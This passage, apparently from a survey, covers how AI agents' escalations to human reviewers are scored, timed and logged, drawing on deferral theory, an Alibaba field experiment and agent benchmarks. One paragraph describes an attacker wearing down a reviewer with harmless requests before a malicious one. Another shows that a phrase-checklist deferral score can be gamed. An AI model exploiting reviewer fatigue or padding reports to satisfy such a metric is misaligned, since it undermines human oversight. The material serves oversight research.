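joint error = P(model keeps the case and is wrong) + P(model defers and the human is wrong)

They prove that the joint error is lowest when the model defers every case in which

q ≥ p

where q is the probability that the human gets this case right and p is the probability that the model's best answer is right. If each deferral also has a cost, the condition becomes q − 1/R ≥ p, where R is the cost ratio. This is the cost rule's threshold for a fallible human, except that q now varies from case to case.

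### Why training needs a substitute loss

The joint error is hard to train on directly. Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, and each step requires knowing which direction is an improvement. The number of errors usually can't show this, because it stays the same after most small steps and jumps only when a step flips a decision.

A surrogate loss is a smoother substitute that training can follow downhill. It is consistent if minimizing it leads to the same decisions as minimizing the joint error, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model. Mozannar and Sontag built a consistent surrogate by giving the model one more possible output, "defer", beside its ordinary answers. For each training case,

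surrogate loss = −log(probability given to the correct answer) − h × log(probability given to "defer")

where h is 1 if the human got the case right and 0 otherwise. At the minimum, the model gives its best answer a probability of p ÷ (1 + q) and "defer" a probability of q ÷ (1 + q). The denominators are equal, so "defer" comes out on top exactly when q is greater than p. If the model has a 60% chance of being right and the human 95%, the two outputs are 0.31 and 0.49, and the model defers. At 50% and 45%, they are 0.34 and 0.31, and it keeps the case.

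A loss without this property can produce a model that never defers. This happened when Mozannar and Sontag extended the loss from Madras and colleagues to a task with ten classes of images. The model's loss on its training images fell to almost zero while the human's stayed constant, so the human always looked like the worse choice.

These methods were designed for classifiers that choose from a fixed list of answers. An agent that writes code over hundreds of steps has no such list, but evaluators can still use the rule to score its escalations.

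### When an escalation helps

Suppose an agent faces 200 refund cases and 200 fraud cases. It gets 60% of the refund cases right, and the human would get 95%. It gets 50% of the fraud cases right, and the human would get 45%. The agent's confidence matches its accuracy, so it is less confident about fraud. The last two columns use the error criterion.

| Policy | Overall accuracy | Escalation precision | Escalation recall |
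|---|---|---|---|
| Agent handles everything | 55% | – | 0% |
| Defer the least confident half (fraud) | 52.5% | 50% | 56% |
| Defer where the human does better (refunds) | 72.5% | 40% | 44% |
| Defer everything | 70% | 45% | 100% |

Deferring the half of cases where the agent is least confident gives worse results than never deferring. Yet it has higher escalation precision and recall than deferring the refund cases, which gives the best results. The error criterion counts an escalation as correct whenever the agent would have been wrong, even if the human would be wrong too.

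An escalation improves the result only if the agent would have been wrong and the human is right. If the agent's and the human's errors are independent, the cases divide as follows.

| | Refund cases | Fraud cases |
|---|---|---|
| Agent wrong, human right: escalating helps | 76 | 45 |
| Agent right, human wrong: escalating harms | 6 | 55 |
| Both right | 114 | 45 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 55 |

Escalating the refund cases gains 76 correct results and loses 6, for a net gain of 70. Escalating the fraud cases produces a net loss of 10. An evaluator who counted only the helpful escalations as needed would rank the two policies correctly, with precisions of 38% and 22.5%. But precision doesn't distinguish the 55 fraud cases in which the human replaced a correct result with a wrong one from escalations that only wasted effort, so evaluators should report the harmful escalations separately.

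The net gain per escalation is q − p, or 0.35 for refunds. Those escalations are worthwhile if an error is at least 2.9 times as bad as an escalation. Escalating the fraud cases is not worthwhile, however bad an error is compared with an escalation.

This label does not suit every reason for escalating. If only a manager may approve a payment, the agent needs the manager's approval even if the manager often misjudges payments.

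### The Alibaba field experiment

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* provides field data on how well people do when they take over from an agent. Its experiment took place in August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, with 647 customer-service workers. For 17 days, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised an AI agent on standardized inquiries and handled their other chats themselves. The other 345 workers handled all their chats themselves. Alibaba labelled the standardized inquiries, 5.8% of all chats, in the same way for both groups.

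On those inquiries, the agent shortened chats by a reported 16.8% and lowered customer ratings by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back about the same issue within seven days did not change significantly.

The paper then matched 11,069 chats that the agent had started with similar chats that a person had handled throughout. The table shows the differences between the matched chats.

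| Type of escalation | Chats | Duration | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical: an algorithm detected an issue beyond the agent's abilities | 4,879 | +19.1% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Emotional: an algorithm detected frustration or doubt | 954 | +40.8% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Human-initiated: the worker took over first | 1,362 | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
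| None | 3,874 | −64.6% | No significant change | −0.86 |

These percentages are regression coefficients for the logarithm of duration, which the paper reports without converting them. Exact conversion gives durations about 21% longer for technical escalations, about 50% longer for emotional ones, and about 48% shorter for chats without escalation.

People made up for the agent's technical failures, but doing so took extra time. They recovered much less when the customer was already frustrated. The probability that the human succeeds therefore depends on both the worker and the condition of the case at handoff.

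Workers were also less active in emotional escalations than in technical ones. After taking over, they sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0, and a language model rated them as proactive in 44% of chats, compared with 58%. The paper suggests that workers make less effort when they think a chat is beyond repair. Alternatively, there may have been less left to ask after a long exchange with the agent.

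Alibaba assigned workers at random, so the experiment is good evidence for the agent's overall effect. It is weaker evidence about the types of escalation, which were not assigned at random. The matching used only what was known at the start, such as the issue, the tone of the customer's first message and the worker's record. Customers who later became frustrated may have had harder problems and might have been unhappy with a person too, while many of the matched customers probably never became frustrated. The 40.8% may therefore partly reflect harder cases. Workers also chose which chats to take over, so their better results may come from that choice as well as from stepping in sooner.

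The experiment also lacks the comparison that learning to defer requires. It compares chats that passed from agent to human with chats a human handled from the start. To measure what escalation gained, Alibaba would have had to let the agent continue with a random share of the chats the algorithm flagged.

### How frequent requests affect the reviewer

If people do worse as escalations pile up, an unneeded escalation costs more than the minutes it takes, because it lowers the chance that the reviewer catches the next real problem. The share of problems that the agent and reviewer catch together is

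problems caught = escalation recall × share of escalated problems that the human catches

Suppose an agent has a recall of 90% and its reviewers catch 90% of the problems they see. The reviewers then catch 81% of all problems. If the agent escalated everything and the extra cases reduced the reviewers' catch rate to 60%, they would catch only 60% of all problems, despite the agent's perfect recall.

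The most direct evidence of such a decline is Anthropic's test with paid testers, who caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session. Each tester saw only one such command, so the test compared different people early and late in a session. Unless Anthropic randomized when the command appeared, the testers who saw it late may have been hastier from the start. The late commands were probably no harder to recognise, because the block rate of Anthropic's automated check did not change with session length.

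Hospitals have dealt with a similar problem for longer, because prescribing software interrupts staff with warnings. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes a study of nurses in British hospitals. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on self-reports. It also compared different nurses at one point in time, so busy wards could have caused both the alerts and the overrides.

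Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes of alert fatigue. Clinicians may have too much to process, or they may stop responding to an alert they have seen many times. If reviewers are overloaded, an agent should escalate less overall, but if they have become less attentive to repeated requests, it should first stop repeating them.

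In the randomized Alibaba experiment, workers with the agent had less routine work. On chats that the agent never touched, they got ratings 0.09 points higher than workers without it, and they switched away from those chats less often. The experiment didn't measure how carefully people handle approval requests, but it suggests that attention spent on one kind of case leaves less for another.

Users' settings for coding agents also suggest habitual approval. They are stronger evidence than the high approval rate that Anthropic reports, since most of the prompts behind that rate were probably for safe commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents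 YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports and finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105. Approval was automatic in 80 of these, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action, for example because it showed a script's name but not what the script would do.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than from growing trust. This is a problem for operators who count approved requests as unneeded escalations. If a tired reviewer approves a dangerous action, the escalation is labelled unneeded and measured precision falls. The operator may then conclude that the agent should ask less, even though it was right to ask and the reviewer missed the problem.

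*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates how the best escalation rate changes when a reviewer becomes less careful as reviews add up. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a set capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews and 125 proposed actions, escalating everything let 57% of the dangerous actions through. Escalating 64% of the actions let 42% through, the lowest share for any escalation rate. Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumed decline and is not a finding about real people.

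The same simulation shows how an attacker could exploit a tiring reviewer by putting harmless requests ahead of a malicious one. After 50 harmless actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time against a policy that escalated 88% of routine actions, but never against one that escalated 26%.

### The human answers that scoring requires

To score escalations by whether they helped, an evaluator needs the agent's answer, the human's answer, and a correct answer established independently of both. Operators' logs seldom contain all three. People answer only the cases that reach them, and the agent may never finish the cases it escalates. The human's decision also often becomes the official result, so the human is always counted as correct in those cases.

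An operator can fill these gaps by having the agent and a human each work through the same random sample of cases, including some that the agent would normally keep. In the example above, 100 refund cases would be enough to show that the human does better, because the margin of error on the 35-point difference is about 11 points. On fraud cases, the human is only 5 points worse, and a sample of 100 would be too small to confirm this because the margin is about 14 points. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 760 cases.

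The human's average accuracy is a poor substitute for their accuracy on the deferred cases. Mozannar and Sontag used real annotators' image labels to simulate a typical person, who was right 95.2% of the time overall, but 91.0% on cats and 97.8% on horses. Their best system classified 51.7% of the images itself, got 99.2% of those right, and deferred the rest to the simulated person, for a combined accuracy of 96.3%. These figures imply that the person got only about 93% of the deferred images right, so using the 95.2% average would have overstated what deferral achieves.

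Mozannar and Sontag had human labels for only 5,000 images in that experiment, which they used to train a model to predict whether the person would be wrong on 50,000 others. They could do this because the surrogate loss depends only on whether the human is right, not on which answer the human gives. To account for reviewer fatigue, the data would also have to record how many requests each person had already handled. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether acceptance rates shift with fatigue and whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise.

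Benchmarks such as HiL-Bench avoid collecting these data by using a simulated human who gives the stored correct answer to any question it accepts. This makes runs cheap and repeatable, and it is reasonable for questions about things the user certainly knows. But because the simulated human is never wrong, the equivalence that Madras and colleagues proved applies. The benchmark can test whether an agent recognises that it needs help, but an agent that allows for people's weaknesses scores no better than one that ignores them. For cases that depend on judgement, evaluators could make the simulated human err as often as real people do on each type of case. If measurements show that people err more as requests accumulate, evaluators could include that effect too.

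## When in a task the agent escalates, and what it says

Precision and recall don't measure whether an agent asked its question before or after doing damage. Suppose an agent has to send an invoice and doesn't know which of two customers it is for. If it sends the invoice to one of them and then asks whether that was right, it has raised a needed escalation, but too late for the answer to prevent a mistake. An evaluator can instead count an escalation as timely only if it came before the first irreversible action that depended on the answer. Agent A from the earlier example raised 180 of 200 needed escalations, a recall of 90%. If 45 of those 180 came after such an action, its timely recall would be 135 ÷ 200, or 67.5%.

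An agent can also ask too early. Many of the gaps in HiL-Bench become visible only after the agent has explored the database or the code, and an agent that asks before looking may ask about something it would have found in the next file.

### How the value of an answer changes during a task

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much an answer helps at different points in a run. They took 84 underspecified tasks from Pu and colleagues' LHAW dataset, switched off the agents' tool for asking questions, and inserted the missing detail as a message from the user. The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the average number of actions that the same model took on the task with complete instructions. They also ran each task with complete instructions and without ever supplying the detail. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini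 3 Flash on all three of LHAW's benchmarks, and DeepSeek V3.2 on MCP-Atlas only.

The table gives the share of tasks that models solved in at least one of three runs. A task may be missing a goal (what the agent should produce), an input (where the data are), or a constraint (a rule or limit).

| Missing detail | Never given | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Complete instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
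| MCP-Atlas, goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 56% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal 10% of the way through a task helped almost as much as learning it at the start, but by 30% most of the benefit was gone. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so 10% means the first or second action. In one task, the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, meaning CSV. By the halfway point, two of three models had built their work around another format and had to throw away three to five actions. By 90%, all three had finished in the wrong format. The benefit of learning missing inputs declined more gradually, perhaps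 because an agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records can often find it by exploring.

The results don't support the claim in the study's summary that any clarification after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than never asking. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents always did better with late information about goals, inputs and constraints than with none, possibly because an agent can rewrite code until it submits it. On MCP-Atlas, the only clear drop below the baseline came when information about inputs arrived at the 90% point, a difference of about two of 28 combinations of task and model. The steep fall for goals is based on 18 combinations, of which 14 succeeded when the information arrived at the 10% point and nine when it arrived at 30%. The SWE-Bench Pro curves are flatter partly because some tasks took a model just one action with complete instructions, so all five messages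 arrived at the same moment.

TheAgentCompany, the third benchmark, is of little use for measuring success because models solved at most 29% of its tasks even with complete instructions, but it does show wasted effort. All the actions agents had taken by 10% of the run also appeared in the runs with complete instructions, but 21.7% of those taken by 90% did not. Some of those extra actions may still have taught the agent something useful.

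To see when agents ask questions on their own, Gulati and colleagues gave three models a question tool in 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, first asking 50% of the way through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. As in LHAW's own tests, the prompt warned that critical information might be missing, which probably raised these rates. Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asks within the best window, but by their own curves GPT-5.2's average was early enough for missing inputs. On TheAgentCompany, when an agent learned the goal made no reliable difference.

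### Asking before the agent is stuck

In the experiment, answers arrived instantly. A real person may take an hour, and an agent with other work can use that time. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that is comparing suppliers and doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time. If it still has to calculate costs, it should ask the manager at once and calculate while it waits. If it has nothing else to do, it should first check whether earlier orders contain the answer.

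In one of their numerical examples, a search has a 50% chance of finding the answer, and the manager is available half the time. An agent with no other work searches first, so the manager answers in 50% of cases. With one unit of other work, its best policy is to ask immediately, search only if the manager is unavailable, and withdraw the question if the search succeeds, so the manager answers in 75% of cases. An evaluator using the information criterion would mark many of these questions as unneeded because the answer was in the records, even though asking first was the better choice.

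### Escalating on a running estimate of success

An agent that can escalate at any step must decide at each one whether to continue. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* treats this as an optimal stopping problem, in which waiting brings more evidence but carries a penalty. The paper studies a junior model that hands its work to a stronger senior model, not to a human, partway through an answer.

The junior keeps a running estimate of its chance of eventually being right. After each step it observes a signal, such as how uncertain it was about the next word, and updates the odds:

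new odds = old odds × (how common the signal is in right answers ÷ how common it is in wrong ones)

A junior that gets 60% of questions right starts with odds of 1.5 of being right. If the first signal is twice as common in wrong answers, the odds fall to 0.75, which is a 43% chance of being right. Developers learn these frequencies from past answers they have marked. The calculation treats the signals as independent, but real signals are not.

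The simplest rule compares handing over now with finishing alone. It escalates at step t if the estimate is below

q − g ÷ L + (T − t) × k ÷ L

where q is the senior's chance of being right, g the cost of handing over, L the cost of a wrong answer, k the cost of each further step and T the total number of steps. The simulation used q = 0.9, g = 0.15, L = 1, k = 0.002 and T = 40, so the threshold starts at 83% and ends at 75%.

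This one-step rule ignores the possibility of carrying on for a while and handing over later. The optimal rule takes it into account by working backwards from the last step:

lowest cost from step t = the smaller of (cost of handing over now) and (k + expected lowest cost from step t + 1)

Because the simulation's penalty for another step was so small, the optimal threshold stayed between 2% and 8% until the last step, where it jumped to 75%. The one-step rule escalated 68% of questions and got 93.4% right. The optimal rule escalated 40%, got 96.0% right and used less computation. A fixed threshold that the researcher had tuned did almost as well, getting 95.8% right with the same amount of computation as the optimal rule. When the penalty for each step was ten times larger, the optimal rule escalated at the start. For an agent that acts in the world, the appropriate penalty for the next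 step can jump like this just before a payment or a deletion, but the model applies the same penalty to every step.

Both rules depend on the accuracy of the estimate. With the one-step threshold, the average extra cost of acting on a wrong estimate is at most

L × average gap between the estimate and the true probability

The true probability here is the best estimate anyone could make from the same signals. Calibration alone is not enough to close the gap, because a junior that always reported 60% would be perfectly calibrated in the simulation, but its reports would not distinguish failing answers from good ones.

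The paper's check with real models was much narrower. A small Qwen coding model could hand over to a larger one on 257 short programming tasks. The small model solved 62.3% of them and the large one 80.9%, but the large model could solve only 54 of the 97 tasks the small one failed. With a fixed threshold of 50%, the small model escalated 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through its answer, and the pair solved 74.7%. Letting the small model finish before deciding whether to escalate took 43% more generated tokens (the word fragments that models produce) to reach about the same accuracy. That figure counts tokens from both models equally, although the large model's cost more. Nobody has yet tried the optimal stopping rule on real models.

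In the same check, the estimate's AUROC rose from 0.51 at the start of an answer, hardly better than chance, to 0.76 by the end. An agent that waits can therefore choose better which cases to escalate, but the human's reply may be less useful by then.

### Why saved runs can't score mid-task questions

Saved runs were enough to test READY's thresholds on finished audits, but they can't be used to score questions that an agent asks mid-task. Suppose an agent in a saved run builds a report on calendar quarters when the user meant fiscal ones. A new policy would have asked at step 2 which quarters the user meant, but every later step in the log follows from the wrong assumption, so the log can't show what the agent would have done with the answer.

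An older method, described in the software paper *contextual* (2018), evaluates single decisions. It keeps only the logged cases in which the new policy would have acted as the old one did. In long tasks, few runs meet this condition. If two policies agree with a probability of 95% at each step, they will agree throughout a 40-step run only 13% of the time. The method also discards every run in which only the new policy would have asked a human.

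Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, examine what can be learned from logs about a similar change: adding a stricter gate that blocks risky tool calls. If the new gate would have blocked nothing in a run, the logged result stands. If it would have ended the run, the operator only has to decide how to value a stopped run. If it would have refused one call and let the agent try something else, the log doesn't show what would have happened next. By analogy, handing over a whole case is like the stopped run, and asking a question is like the refused call.

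From the log of 7,200 saved runs alone, the team could tell only that one such retry gate would lead to harm in between 10% and 45% of runs. They then restored the agent's environment to its state just before each blocked call and reran only what followed. This gave an estimate of 15.8%, compared with 16.5% in a live test. For the two gates they tested, the reruns needed about half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to reach the same decisions. To score questions this way, an evaluator would also need a real or simulated person to answer them.

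Reruns have limits too. When Zhao and colleagues told the agent about a gate, it gave up more often than predicted from the logs. An agent that knows it can ask may likewise plan differently from the start. Replay also failed for a new model, which reproduced none of 99 logged runs.

Saved data can be used to test different rules for when an agent should stop, if the evaluator prepares the data for that purpose. *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (2026) first collects a model's answer and confidence at every stage of a fixed plan for gathering evidence. It can then replay different stopping rules, because retrieving more evidence always leads to the next stored stage and escalating ends the run.

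### Whether the human can act on the escalation

A well-timed escalation still wastes effort if it says only that a case is complex and needs further review. The reviewer then has to open the file and redo the agent's work to find out what is wrong. De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026), in *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, score the text of deferrals in synthetic banking cases. Each deferral gets three scores from 0 to 1:

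- specificity, for naming facts of the case such as a risk score or a missing document
- explanation, for saying why the problem prevents a decision
- resolution, for saying what would settle the case (they call this "boundary shift").

They combine the scores into two measures:

Cosmetic Deadlock Rate = deferrals with specificity or explanation below 0.3 ÷ all deferrals

Deferral Information Utilisation = average of (specificity × explanation × resolution)^(1/3)

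Lower is better for the first and higher is better for the second. The cube root of the product is zero if any score is zero. The Cosmetic Deadlock Rate does not account for resolution, so a deferral can pass without giving the reviewer a next step.

When Llama 3.1 70B followed a written policy, 27.3% of its deferrals were empty by the first measure, and the average on the second was 0.298. A second system added fixed rules outside the model to decide clear-cut cases and write their deferrals from templates. Its figures were 7.4% and 0.766, but the study gives every template deferral a perfect score without checking it. About 41% of the deferrals that the model itself wrote in the second system were empty, so the model's own explanations had not improved. The drop from 27.3% to 7.4% was also not statistically significant (p = 0.162), because the first system deferred so few cases.

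The scores for the model's own text come from a checklist of words and phrases, which a message can easily satisfy without being informative. One deferral in the study mentions only complexity, additional information and risk factors. It scores 0.25 for specificity, including 0.10 for exceeding 30 words. Adding the word "specifically" would add another 0.10 and raise the score above 0.3, the limit for counting as empty. A useful note such as "Passport expired on 3 May. Approve once the customer sends a valid one" would score about 0.10, for containing a number, and count as empty. An agent trained on this checklist would probably learn to use the phrases on it.

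A sounder test is to give reviewers the escalation and record whether they can decide without reopening the case. Specific wording may not be enough. In the timing study, GPT-5.2 asked more specific questions than Claude but completed 3% of sessions to Claude's 11%, though the models differ in many other ways.

### What a log has to record

Evaluators need more than a record that an escalation occurred. The table sets out the fields that these studies suggest.

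| What to record | What an evaluator can then check |
|---|---|
| What the agent had read at each step, and its failed searches | Whether the gap was visible yet, and whether the agent could have filled it alone |
| Every outside change and any harm, with the step and whether it can be undone | Whether the escalation came before the damage |
| The estimate of success at each step, and the threshold in force | Whether the agent had reason to escalate sooner |
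| The full text of the escalation | Whether it names the facts, the obstacle and what would resolve it |
| When the human saw it and answered, the answer, what else they had to look up, and any withdrawal | How long the agent waited, and whether the human redid its work |
| Saved files, the agent's context and remaining budget, and the model version and settings | What would have happened under another policy, by rerunning from that point |

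The first three rows must also cover runs without any escalation, or nobody can find when the agent should have asked. Counting steps is a poor substitute for recording outside changes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions in which only two, renaming an account and messaging the wrong person, changed anything outside. It also matters to record the step at which harm occurred. From one set of 300 runs, Zhao and colleagues could certify that a gate that stops the agent would limit harm to at most 6.4% of runs. Without the timing of each harm, the lowest limit they could certify was 15.9%, because the log didn't show whether the harm came before or after the stop.

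Saving the full state at every step would be expensive and could store a lot of user data, but an operator can skip some steps. Zhao and colleagues prove that a gate with a fixed risk threshold can first block a call only at a step with a higher risk score than every earlier step, so only those states are needed. The same reasoning applies to an agent that escalates when its estimate of success falls below a fixed threshold. If its estimates are 80%, 70%, 75% and 60%, any threshold that would trigger an escalation at the third step would already have triggered one at the second, so the operator can skip the third state.
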